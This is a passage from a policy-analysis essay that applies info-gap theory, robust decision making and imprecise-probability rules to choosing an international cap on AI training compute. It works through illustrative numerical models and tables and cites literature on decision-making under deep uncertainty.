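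In the illustrative model, searching the whole range from 24 to 29 would give the same cap as searching near the estimate, because whenever a higher cap meets the requirement, the lower one does too. A cap of 25 delivers a payoff of 1 wherever danger begins at 25 or above. A cap of 26 does so only if danger begins at 25.8 or above, and a cap of 27 only if it begins at 26.6 or above.

This also supports one of Ben-Haim's more surprising claims, that robustness can stand in for probability. He has proved that, under certain conditions, making a decision more robust also makes it more likely to succeed. In the illustrative model, a cap of 25 is at least as likely as any other to deliver a payoff of 1, whatever the probabilities are. The likelihood of that payoff remains unknown, and it could be very low.

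*Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (Sniedovich, 2009) describes a case in which one option meets the requirement over most of the range and another fails over most of it, yet info-gap ranks the second as more robust because it does better near the estimate. Something similar could happen with caps if low ones had dangers of their own. For example, if a low cap drove states to cheat when the onset was only slightly higher than expected, the search would stop there, even if the cap worked well at most other onsets.

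Sniedovich's objection also applies to the amount of robustness, even where it doesn't affect the ranking. A tolerance of two orders of magnitude means little unless we know how large the errors might be. If negotiators based their estimate on today's methods, algorithmic progress of threefold to sixtyfold a year would use up that tolerance in roughly one to four years.

### When the benefit is uncertain too

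The estimate stops mattering only because the model has a single unknown, but nobody knows exactly what extra compute is worth either. Suppose, again only for illustration, that each order of magnitude of error in the onset comes with a 30 per cent error in the benefit per order of magnitude, while the harm per order stays at 5.

A cap of 25 now has no robustness for a requirement of 1, because any shortfall in the benefit makes it fail. The most robust cap is about 25.7, which tolerates an error of 1.3 orders in the onset and 40 per cent in the benefit. If the benefit error is 10 per cent per order instead of 30, the most robust cap is about 25.2. At 30 per cent per order, lowering the onset estimate from 27 to 26 lowers the most robust cap from 25.7 to 25.3. So the most robust cap does depend on the onset estimate, and also on the assumed relationship between the two errors, for which there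 is little evidence.

Technion's *Environmental Regulation* page summarizes a study by Chisholm and Wintle that found the same sensitivity in South African land use. They compared conserving native vegetation with planting pines when both the carbon price and the water price were uncertain. If the two prices were equally uncertain, conservation was more robust above a certain required reward and the plantation was more robust below it. If the carbon price was much more uncertain than the water price, conservation was more robust. They advised analysts to use whatever they know about the uncertainties, or at least to justify treating them as equal.

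The unit of error also matters. The philosopher Jan Sprenger, whom Sniedovich quotes in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), likes that info-gap lets scientists use their best model directly, but warns that how they measure deviations from the estimate can affect the outcome. If negotiators measured error as a fraction of the estimated FLOP instead of in orders of magnitude, caps of 24, 25 and 26 would tolerate an onset 99.9, 99 and 90 per cent below the estimate, when each cap has to deliver only its own full benefit. The ranking is the same, but the extra protection from a lower cap looks trivial in percentages and large in powers of ten.

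### Setting the inputs in a treaty negotiation

The parties could appoint a panel of experts to make the best estimate, perhaps by taking the median of their answers. The panel would have to specify the methods and date the estimate refers to, and decide how to count improvements made after the main training run. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) points out that recent gains have come from post-training and from using more computation when a model runs, so rules based only on training scale are likely to be incomplete. To give an estimate in training FLOP, the panel would have to assume how much of both a developer will use.

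In the one-unknown version of the model, the estimate doesn't move the cap, so governments would have little reason to fight over it. They would fight over the required benefit instead. Ben-Haim says a requirement can come from a break-even point, a law or the demands of stakeholders, and gives the example of a regulator that demands a failure probability below one in a million per year. Pollution regulators have comparable inputs. Yokomizo and colleagues, in another study on the Technion page, used info-gap to set effluent limits by combining the cost of reducing emissions with the cost to wildlife.

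There is no such standard for the benefits of AI. Governments could start from a concrete goal, such as letting developers keep training models as large as GPT-4, the first above 10^25 FLOP. The requirement would then be at least 1 and the cap at least 25. A treaty might also have to offer each major power enough benefit to make it sign. If one insisted on a payoff of 1 and another on 2, the requirement would be 2 and the cap 26. The most demanding party can therefore raise the cap for everyone, whereas under maximin the most pessimistic party can lower it. This gives each party a reason to exaggerate what it needs.

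The requirement also has to include some benefit, because one that only limited harm would always make the lowest available cap the most robust. If governments would accept a payoff of −1, the most robust cap would be 23, and accepting larger losses would lower it further.

In the illustrative model, the most robust cap is 24 plus the required benefit, so negotiating over the requirement is the same as negotiating over the cap. Info-gap adds the margin of error that each choice leaves. If the estimate is 27, Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP has no margin for its full benefit of 3, while MIRI's 10^24 has a margin of three orders of magnitude but offers no benefit above the baseline.

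Negotiators could also agree on a margin first and then take the highest cap that allows it. A margin of two orders of magnitude below an estimate of 27 would give a cap of 25, provided the cap had to deliver its full benefit throughout the band. The estimate would then matter a great deal, since lowering it to 26 would lower the cap to 24. Applying maximin to a range that starts at 25 would also give a cap of 25, so the parties would again be arguing about how low the onset might be.

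## Robust decision making: testing caps against many scenarios

Unlike info-gap analysis, robust decision making (RDM) does not need to start from a best estimate of the danger onset. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed RDM at RAND around 2000 to test policies by computer in very large numbers of possible futures. Planners who write scenarios by hand usually stop at two or three. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts RDM with the usual practice of using models and data to describe a best-estimate future.

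### The procedure

An RDM study has five steps:

1. Analysts and decision makers frame the problem. They list the quantities they cannot control, the policies they could adopt and the outcomes they care about, and they agree on a model that connects them.
2. They run each policy through the model in many scenarios. A scenario assigns one possible value to every uncertain quantity.
3. They use an algorithm to find what the failures have in common, which is called scenario discovery.
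4. They redesign the policies to cope with those conditions and test them again, adding new scenarios that might break the new versions.
5. They show decision makers the trade-offs between the policies that remain.

Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, calls this "deliberation with analysis", since the people affected by the decision take part throughout.

The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used the method in their 2012 study of the Colorado River. They combined projections of river flow with six scenarios for water demand and two for dam operation, giving 23,508 futures running to 2060. One of their goals was to keep Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet. They found that the lower states' supply was at risk if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million.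 Officials could prepare for that condition more easily than for an unsorted list of failed simulations.

Maximin, minimax regret and info-gap each return a cap, or a set of tied caps, once the parties have supplied the inputs, but robust decision making (RDM) does not have to. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, quote a 2006 paper in which Lempert and his co-authors wrote that "RDM does not determine the best strategy". RDM is meant to reduce a complicated problem to a few trade-offs that decision makers can weigh.

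Even so, RDM's developers recommend that, in the final choice, decision makers prefer a policy that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures to one that does best in a single expected future. Mogensen and Thorstad call this standard robust satisficing. In their 2003 book, Lempert, Popper and Bankes define a robust strategy as one with small regret over a wide range of plausible futures, using different measures of value. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance on how small the regret has to be, and presume that users set their own limit.

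### Six caps in six scenarios

That limit determines which cap is chosen in the illustrative model, whose numbers are not estimates. The cap, c, can be any whole number from 24 to 29, and danger begins at a different one of those numbers, t, in each of six scenarios. As before, regret is t − c if the cap is too low and 4 × (c − t) if it is too high. For each cap, the table shows the number of scenarios in which regret stays within a given limit.

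| Cap | Limit 1 | Limit 2 | Limit 3 | Limit 4 | Limit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 25 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 26 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 27 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 28 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 29 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If a regret of up to 2 is acceptable, caps of 24, 25, 26 and 27 each pass in three scenarios, so MIRI's ceiling and Aguirre's score the same. If the limit is 4, only a cap of 25 passes in every scenario. If the limit is 5, caps of 24 and 25 both do.

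A regret limit of 4 gives the same answer as minimax regret, because 4 is the smallest limit that any fixed cap can meet in all six scenarios. Tightening the limit until only one cap remains is therefore equivalent to applying minimax regret. If the limit stays at 5, robust satisficing gives no reason to prefer a cap of 25 to one of 24, even though 25 has the lower maximum regret. Mogensen and Thorstad ask what justifies settling for an acceptable policy in such cases, since someone can value robustness and still look for the most robust option.

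The count also does not show how badly a cap fails. At a limit of 2, caps of 24 and 27 both fail three times, but the largest regret is 5 for the cap of 24 and 12 for the cap of 27. An analyst following the RDM procedure would report these largest regrets alongside the count and let the negotiators decide how much they matter.

The 2003 definition also requires a strategy to do well under different measures of value, so a full test would vary the harm ratio. At a ratio of 10, a cap of 25 has a regret of 9 if danger begins at 24. No fixed cap keeps regret to 4 or less over the whole range at this ratio, because the cap would have to be at least 25 in case danger begins at 29, and no higher than about 24.4 in case it begins at 24.

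### Redesigning the policy

When no option passes, the next step in RDM is to look for a better one. In the table, at a limit of 2 and the original harm ratio of 5, a cap of 24 passes if danger begins at 24, 25 or 26, and a cap of 27 passes if it begins at 27, 28 or 29. Together they cover all six scenarios, so a policy that could switch from one to the other might pass in all of them.

Suppose a test could reliably show whether danger begins above or below 26.5. The treaty could then set a cap of 24.5 if danger begins below that point and 27 if it begins above it. Regret would be at most 2, half the lowest maximum regret that any fixed cap can achieve. At a harm ratio of 10, caps of 24.25 and 26.75 would keep regret within 2.25, so the treaty could meet a limit of 4, which it could not do without the test.

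This assumes that the test gives its answer at once and is always right. If states kept the low cap while waiting for the result, they would lose some benefit. If the test indicated a high onset when danger began at 24, the cap of 27 would have a regret of 12. The test's accuracy is therefore another uncertainty to include in the next round of scenarios. No such test exists yet, but the calculation shows how valuable one would be.

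### When the danger point moves

So far, t has combined the compute level at which danger begins today with how fast better algorithms lower that level. An RDM study can vary the two separately. The table shows how long a fixed cap of 25 would stay below the onset at three of the published rates of algorithmic progress, assuming each rate stays constant.

| Onset today | 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
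|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | already above | already above | already above |
| 25 | 0 years | 0 years | 0 years |
| 26 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| 27 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 28 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 29 | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 2.2 years |

If danger begins at 27 today, the cap starts with a margin of two orders of magnitude. With threefold annual progress, the onset falls by 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, so the margin lasts 2 ÷ 0.48 = 4.2 years. It lasts 2.6 years with sixfold progress and 1.1 years with sixtyfold progress.

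If states would need two years to agree on a new cap, the cap counts as a failure when the onset drops below it in less than two years. This happens in 10 of the 18 scenarios. Lowering the cap to 24 would reduce the failures to 7, but would lose one unit of benefit for as long as the cap stayed below the onset.

Scenario discovery describes the failures in terms that negotiators can use. A common algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, cuts thin slices off the edges of the set of scenarios, choosing the cuts that leave the highest proportion of failures in what remains. It stops at a simple block of conditions, then searches the scenarios outside it for another. Analysts judge a block by its density, the share of its scenarios that are failures, and its coverage, the share of all failures that fall inside it.

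In this example, a good first block is "danger begins at 26 or below today". Eight of its nine scenarios are failures, so its density is 89 per cent. It contains eight of the ten failures overall, so its coverage is 80 per cent. The other two failures form a second block, in which progress is sixtyfold and danger begins at 27 or 28. A cap of 25 is therefore likely to fail within two years if danger already begins at 10^26 FLOP or lower. At the fastest rate of progress, it could fail even if danger begins at 10^28 FLOP.

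With only two uncertainties, a simple formula gives the failure region without an algorithm. The cap fails if today's onset is below 25 plus the amount the onset falls in two years. That threshold is about 26.0, 26.6 or 28.6 at the three rates. The boundary is a sloping line, which the blocks only approximate. The algorithm becomes useful in a realistic model, which might have dozens of uncertain quantities and no such formula.

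The failure region also shows which disagreements matter. If one government expects threefold progress and another expects sixfold, they don't need to settle the dispute as long as they agree that danger begins above 10^27 FLOP, because the cap lasts two years at either rate. If one of them takes the sixtyfold estimate seriously, the rate of progress becomes the most important thing to investigate.

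### Signs for revising the cap

A fixed compute cap loses its margin as algorithms improve, even if everyone obeys it. Heim and Koessler see these improvements as natural progress rather than evasion, because a developer who cuts compute without better algorithms also gets a less capable model.

RDM studies often deal with changes like this by making the policy adaptive. The parties choose signposts, the conditions they will monitor, and triggers, the values that set off a response agreed in advance. In the Colorado study, the signposts were the levels of two reservoirs and the river's flow over the previous five years. When these fell below set values, the simulated manager carried out the next measure on a prepared list, such as conserving water or reusing wastewater.

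Inspectors cannot measure the danger onset directly, but they could measure how quickly the compute needed for a fixed ability is falling. Each year they could train a model to the same test score with the best methods available and record the FLOP it took. If a score that took 10^22 FLOP last year took 1.7 × 10^21 this year, progress was sixfold, and the treaty would cut the cap by the same factor. At that rate, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would fall to about 1.7 × 10^24 after one year and 2.8 × 10^23 after two. The method needs no estimate of where danger begins, because the cap falls at the same rate as the onset and the ratio between them stays constant. However, a cap that was first set above the onset would remain above it.

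The measurement could also mislead. If the gains from some innovations grow with compute, a small test run might understate progress in runs near the cap. Developers might also keep their best methods secret from the inspectors.

A treaty that made the cut automatic would avoid the two-year delay. If every change needed new negotiations, states would have to begin them while the margin was still as large as the amount they expected it to shrink over those two years. That amount is about one order of magnitude if progress is threefold a year, 1.6 if sixfold and 3.6 if sixtyfold. If danger began at 10^27 and the cap were 10^25, the margin would be two orders of magnitude, which is too small from the start at the sixtyfold rate.

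Automatic cuts would eventually make the cap too low to enforce. A cap starting at 10^25 FLOP would reach 10^22, the level at which monitoring would begin under MIRI's proposal, after 6.3 years if algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, 3.9 years if sixfold, or 1.7 years if sixtyfold. The treaty would then need another response prepared in advance, such as tighter restrictions on algorithmic research or on who may own chips.

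Other signposts could give earlier warning. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend observable triggers in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted under the researchers' direction. These include AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks on their own and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. The researchers propose these triggers as reasons for governments to drop plans that assume slow progress, and do not link them to a compute cap. The second would suit a cap well, because automated research could speed up algorithmic progress before inspectors saw it in their yearly measurements. They add that frontier developers are in the best position to track such automation but may be reluctant to share what they find.

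Drescher (2026) raises a related problem in *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance*. If everyone has an incentive to keep the relevant information secret, a signpost may warn governments only when it is already time to act. They would then have to prepare for many situations that will never arise. They might need to start with a lower cap, or to require verified reporting from developers before the treaty takes effect.

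### What researchers have written about AI

No published study appears to have run RDM on a compute cap. In June 2026, Drescher knew of nobody using these methods in AI governance, and proposes a think tank, a consultancy or a software project to introduce them. The literature is mostly proposals and general arguments.

Max Reddel makes the most detailed proposal in two online articles. *Model Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty* introduces the methods, and *Rebooting AI Governance* outlines how researchers could apply them to AI. Reddel would build an agent-based model, a simulation in which developers, regulators and the public each follow their own rules and react to one another. The uncertain quantities would include the number of secret laboratories and the rate at which effective compute improves, and the policies would include chip tracking, audits and licences. A search algorithm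 would then look for combinations of policies that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on another. Reddel calls his examples rough and preliminary and reports no results.

The MTAIR project aimed to turn a map of hypotheses about AI risk into a model that calculates probabilities, such as the chance of a given catastrophe. An analyst using robust decision making (RDM) could use the same model but would vary its inputs to see which ones make a policy fail. The two approaches need much of the same modelling work, so a group that had used one would be well placed to try the other.

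Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, makes a general case for using such methods in a period of rapid social change, arguing that relying on predictions then can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions. He proposes that experts use several models and work with the public and decision makers to find robust solutions. This approach would suit treaty talks in which each side distrusts the other's forecasts, although negotiators have incentives to choose models that favor their own position.

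*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends RDM for deciding how governments should prepare for AI emergencies, rather than for setting a compute ceiling. It suggests prioritizing measures that are useful in many futures or that protect against the worst ones at low cost, and revisiting the plan when conditions reach agreed signposts. Sarma and colleagues likewise favor investments that are useful whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical expertise and the ability to evaluate AI systems.

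A compute cap is harder to justify on these grounds because it causes large losses in the futures where it proves unnecessary. Sarma and colleagues warn that the losses from excessive precaution are spread out and delayed, and that nobody can count the innovations that researchers never pursued. Negotiators may therefore underestimate the regret from a cap that is too low. Still, some of the measures needed for a cap, such as tracking chips and measuring algorithmic progress, would be useful even if states later chose a higher limit or none.

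### Whether the choice of scenarios is a hidden prior

RDM is supposed to avoid relying on a single probability distribution, but counting scenarios can reintroduce one. Mogensen and Thorstad trace the problem to an early definition of robustness for planning problems, given by Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta in 1972. Under this definition, a first decision is robust if it leaves open a large share of the acceptable later outcomes. The three noted that this is equivalent to treating all outcomes as equally likely and giving acceptable ones a value of 1 and the rest 0.

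The illustrative model has the same weakness. With a regret limit of 2, caps of 24 to 27 tied, each passing in three scenarios. If the analyst adds scenarios at the half-steps (24.5, 25.5 and so on), a cap of 24 passes in five of the 11 scenarios and caps of 25, 26 and 27 each pass in six. The cap of 24 drops out of the tie even though the evidence about AI is unchanged. If the analyst spaces the scenarios evenly by FLOP instead of by powers of ten, a cap of 27 passes in more than 99 per cent of them and a cap of 25 in about 1 per cent. A uniform prior gave equally unstable answers.

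In the discussion of *Model Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, a reader objected that the choice of scenarios seemed arbitrary. Reddel accepted the concern and agreed that planning around wildly unrealistic worst cases would be counterproductive, but he pointed out that researchers have developed methods for selecting relevant scenarios, which they can combine with judgement. These methods can make the selection more careful but not neutral, and the parties to a treaty would probably argue about it.

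The spacing of the scenarios doesn't matter when a policy meets the limit across the whole range. With a limit of 4, a cap of 25 is acceptable wherever danger begins between 24 and 29, however many scenarios the analyst places in each part of the range. The same is true of the two-cap policy with a limit of 2. These results depend on the ends of the range, as minimax regret does, but not on a count of scenarios.

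When no policy passes in every scenario, the analyst can report the conditions under which policies fail instead of the number of failures. The parties would then have to judge whether it is plausible enough that danger begins at or below 10^26 FLOP today. This brings probability back in a limited form, similar to break-even analysis, and the parties can see what they are judging. Adding scenarios can also help when the aim is to find exceptions. Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early RDM study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies in which analysts selected 1,611 futures for their main comparison and finally searched the wider set of possibilities for counterexamples.

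Mogensen and Thorstad also mention testing each policy against many probability distributions instead of many single futures. A policy would then be robust if its expected result were acceptable under every distribution compatible with the evidence. This method avoids giving every scenario the same weight, but the analyst must decide which distributions to include.

### Whether the model is good enough to test anything

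The Colorado analysts had a detailed simulation of the river, historical flow records, and reconstructions of older climates. No comparable model exists for AI danger. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters can't check their methods against a past arrival of human-level AI, and that the field's influential models lack independent validation. They want outside researchers to stress-test those models as thoroughly as climate models are tested. Without such testing, thousands of simulations could give false confidence because they would all share the same mistakes.

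A mistake about the shape of the harm can change which caps pass. In the step variant, with a fixed loss of 10 and a regret limit of 4, a cap of 25 no longer passes in all six scenarios, because its regret is 9 if danger begins at 24. A cap of 24 also fails, with a regret of 5 if danger begins at 29. An analyst who had tested only the base case would have told negotiators that 25 was acceptable in all six scenarios.

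Lempert handles this kind of problem by using several models. Running both versions of the formula gives 12 scenarios. A cap of 25 passes in 11 of them, and a cap of 24 passes in 10. But the one failure at 25 comes from crossing the danger point, while both failures at 24 come from giving up benefits. If the fixed loss stands for extinction, the higher score is a poor reason to choose 25. Using several models exposes this problem, but the parties still have to decide how much crossing the danger point should count.

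A poor model is also more useful for finding failures than for proving that a policy is safe. Simple division shows that fast algorithmic progress could use up a margin of two orders of magnitude in about a year. This result does not depend on the harm ratio or on whether harm arrives gradually or all at once. Anyone who disputes it must argue that progress will be slower or the margin larger. The tests cover only the dangers that the modellers thought to include, so a developer or government should not treat passing them all as evidence that a cap is safe.

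It is also uncertain whether RDM leads to better decisions than other methods. Lempert and his co-authors wrote in 2006 that this would have to be tested empirically. In 2020, Mogensen and Thorstad considered the methods too young to have a suitable track record, partly because researchers designed them for policies whose effects take decades to appear.

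## Imprecise probabilities: deciding with a set of distributions

A government that cannot defend one probability distribution for the danger onset may still be able to reject many, such as any that gives danger below 10^25 FLOP a probability near 0 or 1. With imprecise probabilities, it uses all the distributions it cannot reject, called a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a complete and precise opinion. The government believes whatever all the members agree on and suspends judgement about the rest.

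Keeping the opinions separate preserves information that an average can distort. In an example adapted from the encyclopedia, two advisers both think that AI-assisted pandemics and AI-assisted blackouts are independent. One adviser gives each event a probability of 1/3, and the other gives each 2/3. Averaging their distributions gives each event a probability of 1/2 and the two together 5/18. If the events were independent, the probability of both would be 1/4, so the average implies a link between them that neither adviser believes in.

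Each distribution in the set gives an option an expected value. The smallest is the option's lower expectation and the largest is its upper expectation. The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book helped establish the term "imprecise probabilities", interpreted the lower expectation as the most someone would pay for a gamble and the upper expectation as the least they would accept for selling it. At prices in between, they would neither buy nor sell. Someone with a single distribution has one price for each gamble, so they must find at least one side of every bet acceptable.

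### Ninety per cent uniform, ten per cent anything

Suppose that in the illustrative model, whose numbers are not estimates, the parties put 90 per cent of the weight on the uniform distribution from 24 to 29. The other 10 per cent can follow any distribution over the same range. The resulting set includes a distribution with all of that 10 per cent on an onset of 24, another with all of it on 29, and others with it spread out.

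Under the uniform distribution, the probability that danger begins below 25 is 20 per cent. That distribution has 90 per cent of the weight, so it contributes 18 percentage points, and the free weight adds between 0 and 10. The probability therefore ranges from 18 to 28 per cent. Raising the cap is worthwhile only while this probability is below 20 per cent, so going above 25 is worthwhile under some distributions in the set but not others.

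To find the lower and upper expectations, let x be the cap minus 24. Under the uniform distribution, the cap exceeds the onset with probability x/5, and the average overshoot is then x/2. The expected harm is 5 × x/5 × x/2 = x²/2, which leaves an expected payoff of x − x²/2. The free weight does most damage at an onset of 24, where the payoff is −4x, and none at or above the cap, where the payoff is x. This gives

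lower expectation = 0.9 × (x − x²/2) − 0.1 × 4x = 0.5x − 0.45x²

upper expectation = 0.9 × (x − x²/2) + 0.1 × x = x − 0.45x².

| Cap | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 24.56 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 25.11 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 26 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| 27 | −2.55 | −1.05 |
| 29 | −8.75 | −6.25 |

A cap of 27 is easy to reject because even its upper expectation is below the 0 that a cap of 24 guarantees. Choosing among the lower caps requires a decision rule.

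### Maximizing the lowest expected value

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that a decision maker should pick the option with the highest lower expectation. This is maximin applied to distributions instead of outcomes. In the worked set, the lower expectation peaks at x = 0.5 ÷ 0.9, which gives a cap of 24.56, 0.44 orders of magnitude below the cap for the uniform distribution alone.

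The best-known argument for such rules comes from a choice between bets devised by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and also prefer betting on "not red" to betting on "not blue". No single distribution fits both preferences, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse. The lowest-expected-value rule fits both, because the probability of blue could be as low as 0, compared with 1/3 for red, and the probability of "not blue" could be as low as 1/3, compared with 2/3 for "not red".

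These preferences violate the sure-thing principle, an axiom of Savage's theory of expected utility. Under this principle, a choice between two options should depend only on the cases where their results differ. The bets on red and blue both lose if the marble is yellow, and the bets on "not red" and "not blue" both win, so the yellow case should not affect either choice. Heal and Millner (2015), in *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?*, concede that the principle is hard to dispute in isolation. They object that, together with Savage's other axioms, it requires people to assign a probability to every event, however poor their information. They would keep the principle where sound probabilities exist, and allow other rules where many untested models disagree and a great deal is at stake.

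### Giving some weight to the best case

A decision maker who finds this rule too pessimistic can take a weighted average of the lower and upper expectations, as the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed doing with the worst and best outcomes. With equal weights, the set in the worked example gives a cap of 24.83. Changing the weights can move the cap anywhere between 24.56 and 25.11.

In the smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, the decision maker weights each distribution by its credibility and calculates an option's expected payoff under each one. The decision maker then applies a function φ to these expected payoffs and takes the weighted average of the results. Because φ flattens as payoffs rise, a shortfall in expected payoff lowers the average more than an equal gain raises it.

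This example uses two equally credible members of the worked set, one with all the free weight at 24 and one with all of it at 29. If φ is linear, the model reduces to ordinary expected value, and the cap is 24.83. If φ(v) = −e^(−2v), the cap is 24.74, and the pessimistic distribution has an effective weight of 68 per cent at that cap instead of 50. With stronger aversion, φ(v) = −e^(−10v), the cap is 24.58, and it approaches 24.56 as the aversion grows. The cap falls because the two expected payoffs differ by 0.5x, so a lower cap brings them closer together.

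Heal and Millner like that this model separates probabilities calculated within a scientific model from subjective judgements about which model to trust. This helps with climate change, where physical models produce the distributions, but for the danger onset both kinds of probability would be judgements. Parties who could agree on how credible each distribution is might also be close to agreeing on a single average of them.

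### Keeping every cap that could be best

The philosopher Isaac Levi thought a rational person need not always reduce a set of distributions to one ranking of the options. His test of E-admissibility keeps an option if at least one distribution in the set gives it the highest expected value.

If all the free weight in the worked set is at 24, it adds 10 percentage points to the probability of danger, and the uniform part adds the other 10 needed to reach 1/5 at a cap of 24.56. If all the free weight is above the cap, the uniform part has to supply all 20 points, which it does at 25.11. Other distributions in the set give every value in between, so E-admissibility keeps all caps from 24.56 to 25.11 and gives no basis for choosing among them.

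Elga (2010) explains in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that Levi's full rule adds conditions that depend on the decision maker's values. One could be to choose the remaining option with the best worst outcome, which would give a cap of 24.56, the same as the lowest-expected-value rule. Another could be to choose the one that lets the most benefit through, which would give 25.11.

Under Truman Bewley's approach, as Heal and Millner describe it, a decision-maker prefers one option to another only if it has a higher expected value under every distribution. In the worked set, for any cap outside the range from 24.56 to 25.11, some other cap is better under every distribution, but no two caps within the range can be ranked. Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that people keep what they have unless a change is better under every distribution. A treaty with a cap of 25 would then stay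 at 25. Heal and Millner consider the approach honest when information is very poor but also very conservative, since it could leave two policies unranked even if 999 of 1,000 distributions favored one of them.

### How much weight to leave free

The parties chose 10 per cent for the free weight, and other values give different results.

| Free weight | Cap with the highest lower expectation | E-admissible caps |
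|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 25 |
| 5% | 24.79 | 24.79 to 25.05 |
| 10% | 24.56 | 24.56 to 25.11 |
| 20% | 24 | 24 to 25.25 |
| 50% | 24 | 24 to 26 |
| 80% or more | 24 | 24 to 29 |

The lowest-expected-value rule reaches 24 at a free weight of 20 per cent because that weight, placed at 24, is enough by itself to make the chance of danger one in five. At a harm ratio of k, a free weight of 1/k is enough to bring the rule to 24, which means 2 per cent at a ratio of 50 and 0.1 per cent at 1,000. Someone who sets the ratio with human extinction in mind will therefore get the bottom of the range from this rule if they have almost any doubt about the distribution.

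When all the weight is free, the set contains every distribution over the range. The lowest expected payoff for each cap then comes from the distribution that puts all its probability on the worst onset, so the rule becomes maximin. E-admissibility rules out no cap, because each would be best if danger were certain to begin exactly at that cap. The Hurwicz average gives 29 if the worst case has less than 1/5 of the weight and 24 if it has more, rather than a compromise between the two.

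Inertia has a perverse effect when the set is very wide. Once the free weight reaches 80 per cent, no other cap does better than 29 under every distribution. A government that followed Bewley's rule would leave developers unrestricted if it had no cap in force, and would keep a cap of 24 if it already had one, because in either case no change would be better under every distribution in its set.

MIRI's ceiling becomes E-admissible at a free weight of 20 per cent, and Aguirre's at two-thirds. In the step variant with a free weight of 10 per cent, all these rules give a cap of 24 if the fixed loss is 10. If the fixed loss is 4, the lowest-expected-value rule gives a cap of 29, and E-admissibility keeps caps from 27.6 to 29.

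### Are the edges any less arbitrary?

Critics can object that a free weight of 10 per cent has no more evidence for it than the uniform distribution did. Doubling the weight lowers the cap by more than half an order of magnitude, so the boundaries of the set can matter as much as the choice of a prior. Elga notes that some philosophers would make those boundaries vague. A government would still have to derive a definite cap from the set.

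The set does help with some disputes, such as which scale is neutral. Earlier, a uniform distribution over powers of ten gave a cap of 10^25 FLOP, while one over the FLOP count itself gave about 2 × 10^28. The parties can put both distributions in the set, along with all mixtures of the two. The lowest-expected-value rule then gives 10^25, because danger tends to begin earlier under that distribution. E-admissibility keeps every cap from 10^25 to 2 × 10^28. Neither side has to accept that its distribution was wrong, but this might not matter to a side that wanted the higher cap, since the first rule still gives the lower one.

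Including every distribution would remove the need to choose a scale, since the set of all distributions is the same on both scales. But the answer would then depend entirely on the ends of the plausible range, as it does in maximin. The objection is therefore right that setting the edges of the set takes judgement. The parties can still check which conclusions hold when the edges change. In the table, for example, every distribution favors a cap of 26 or less as long as the free weight is at most 50 per cent. Parties who disagree about whether the weight should be 5 or 40 per cent could still agree to reject 27.

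### Wider sets for higher stakes

A single set also treats confidence as all or nothing, a limitation Hill (2013) tries to remove in *Confidence and decision*. In his example, a governor must decide whether to allow a factory whose fumes might damage crops. The experts disagree somewhat, but a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 represents their views fairly well, so the governor approves the factory. He is then asked to approve genetically modified maize on the same land. The probability that its pollen will reach other farms is the same, but the benefits and possible damage are both a thousand times greater. An expected-value calculation gives the same answer in both cases, yet the governor is not sure enough of the estimate to rely on it for the larger decision.

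Hill illustrates this with an urn of a million balls. The governor knows that at most 10,000 are red, and his advisers estimate that at most ten are. A bet wins $10,000 if he draws a blue ball and loses $1 million if he draws a red one. If he trusts the advisers, the bet's expected value is at least $9,989.90, and he accepts. When the amounts are a thousand times larger, he relies only on what he knows for certain. The chance of a red ball could then be as high as 1 per cent, which would make the expected value −$100,000, so he refuses. He could not make both choices if he judged each bet by its lowest expected value over the same set of distributions.

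Hill therefore uses a family of nested sets of distributions. Narrow sets support many probability judgements, but with little confidence, while wide sets support only judgements that the decision maker holds firmly. The higher the stakes, the wider the set the decision maker must use. In the version he studies in detail, an option's stakes are its worst possible outcome, and the decision maker compares options by their lowest expected values, each calculated over the set that matches the option's stakes.

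The worst payoff of a cap in the base case is −4x, so a higher cap has higher stakes. Suppose, for illustration, that the free weight rises by 2.5 percentage points for each unit of possible loss. The parties would then judge a cap of 25 with 10 per cent free and a cap of 29 with 50 per cent free. The best cap is 24.52, where the free weight is about 5 per cent. A fixed set with the same free weight would have given 24.78. The stakes-based cap is lower because raising a cap both increases the possible harm and leaves the parties fewer probability judgements with which to defend it.

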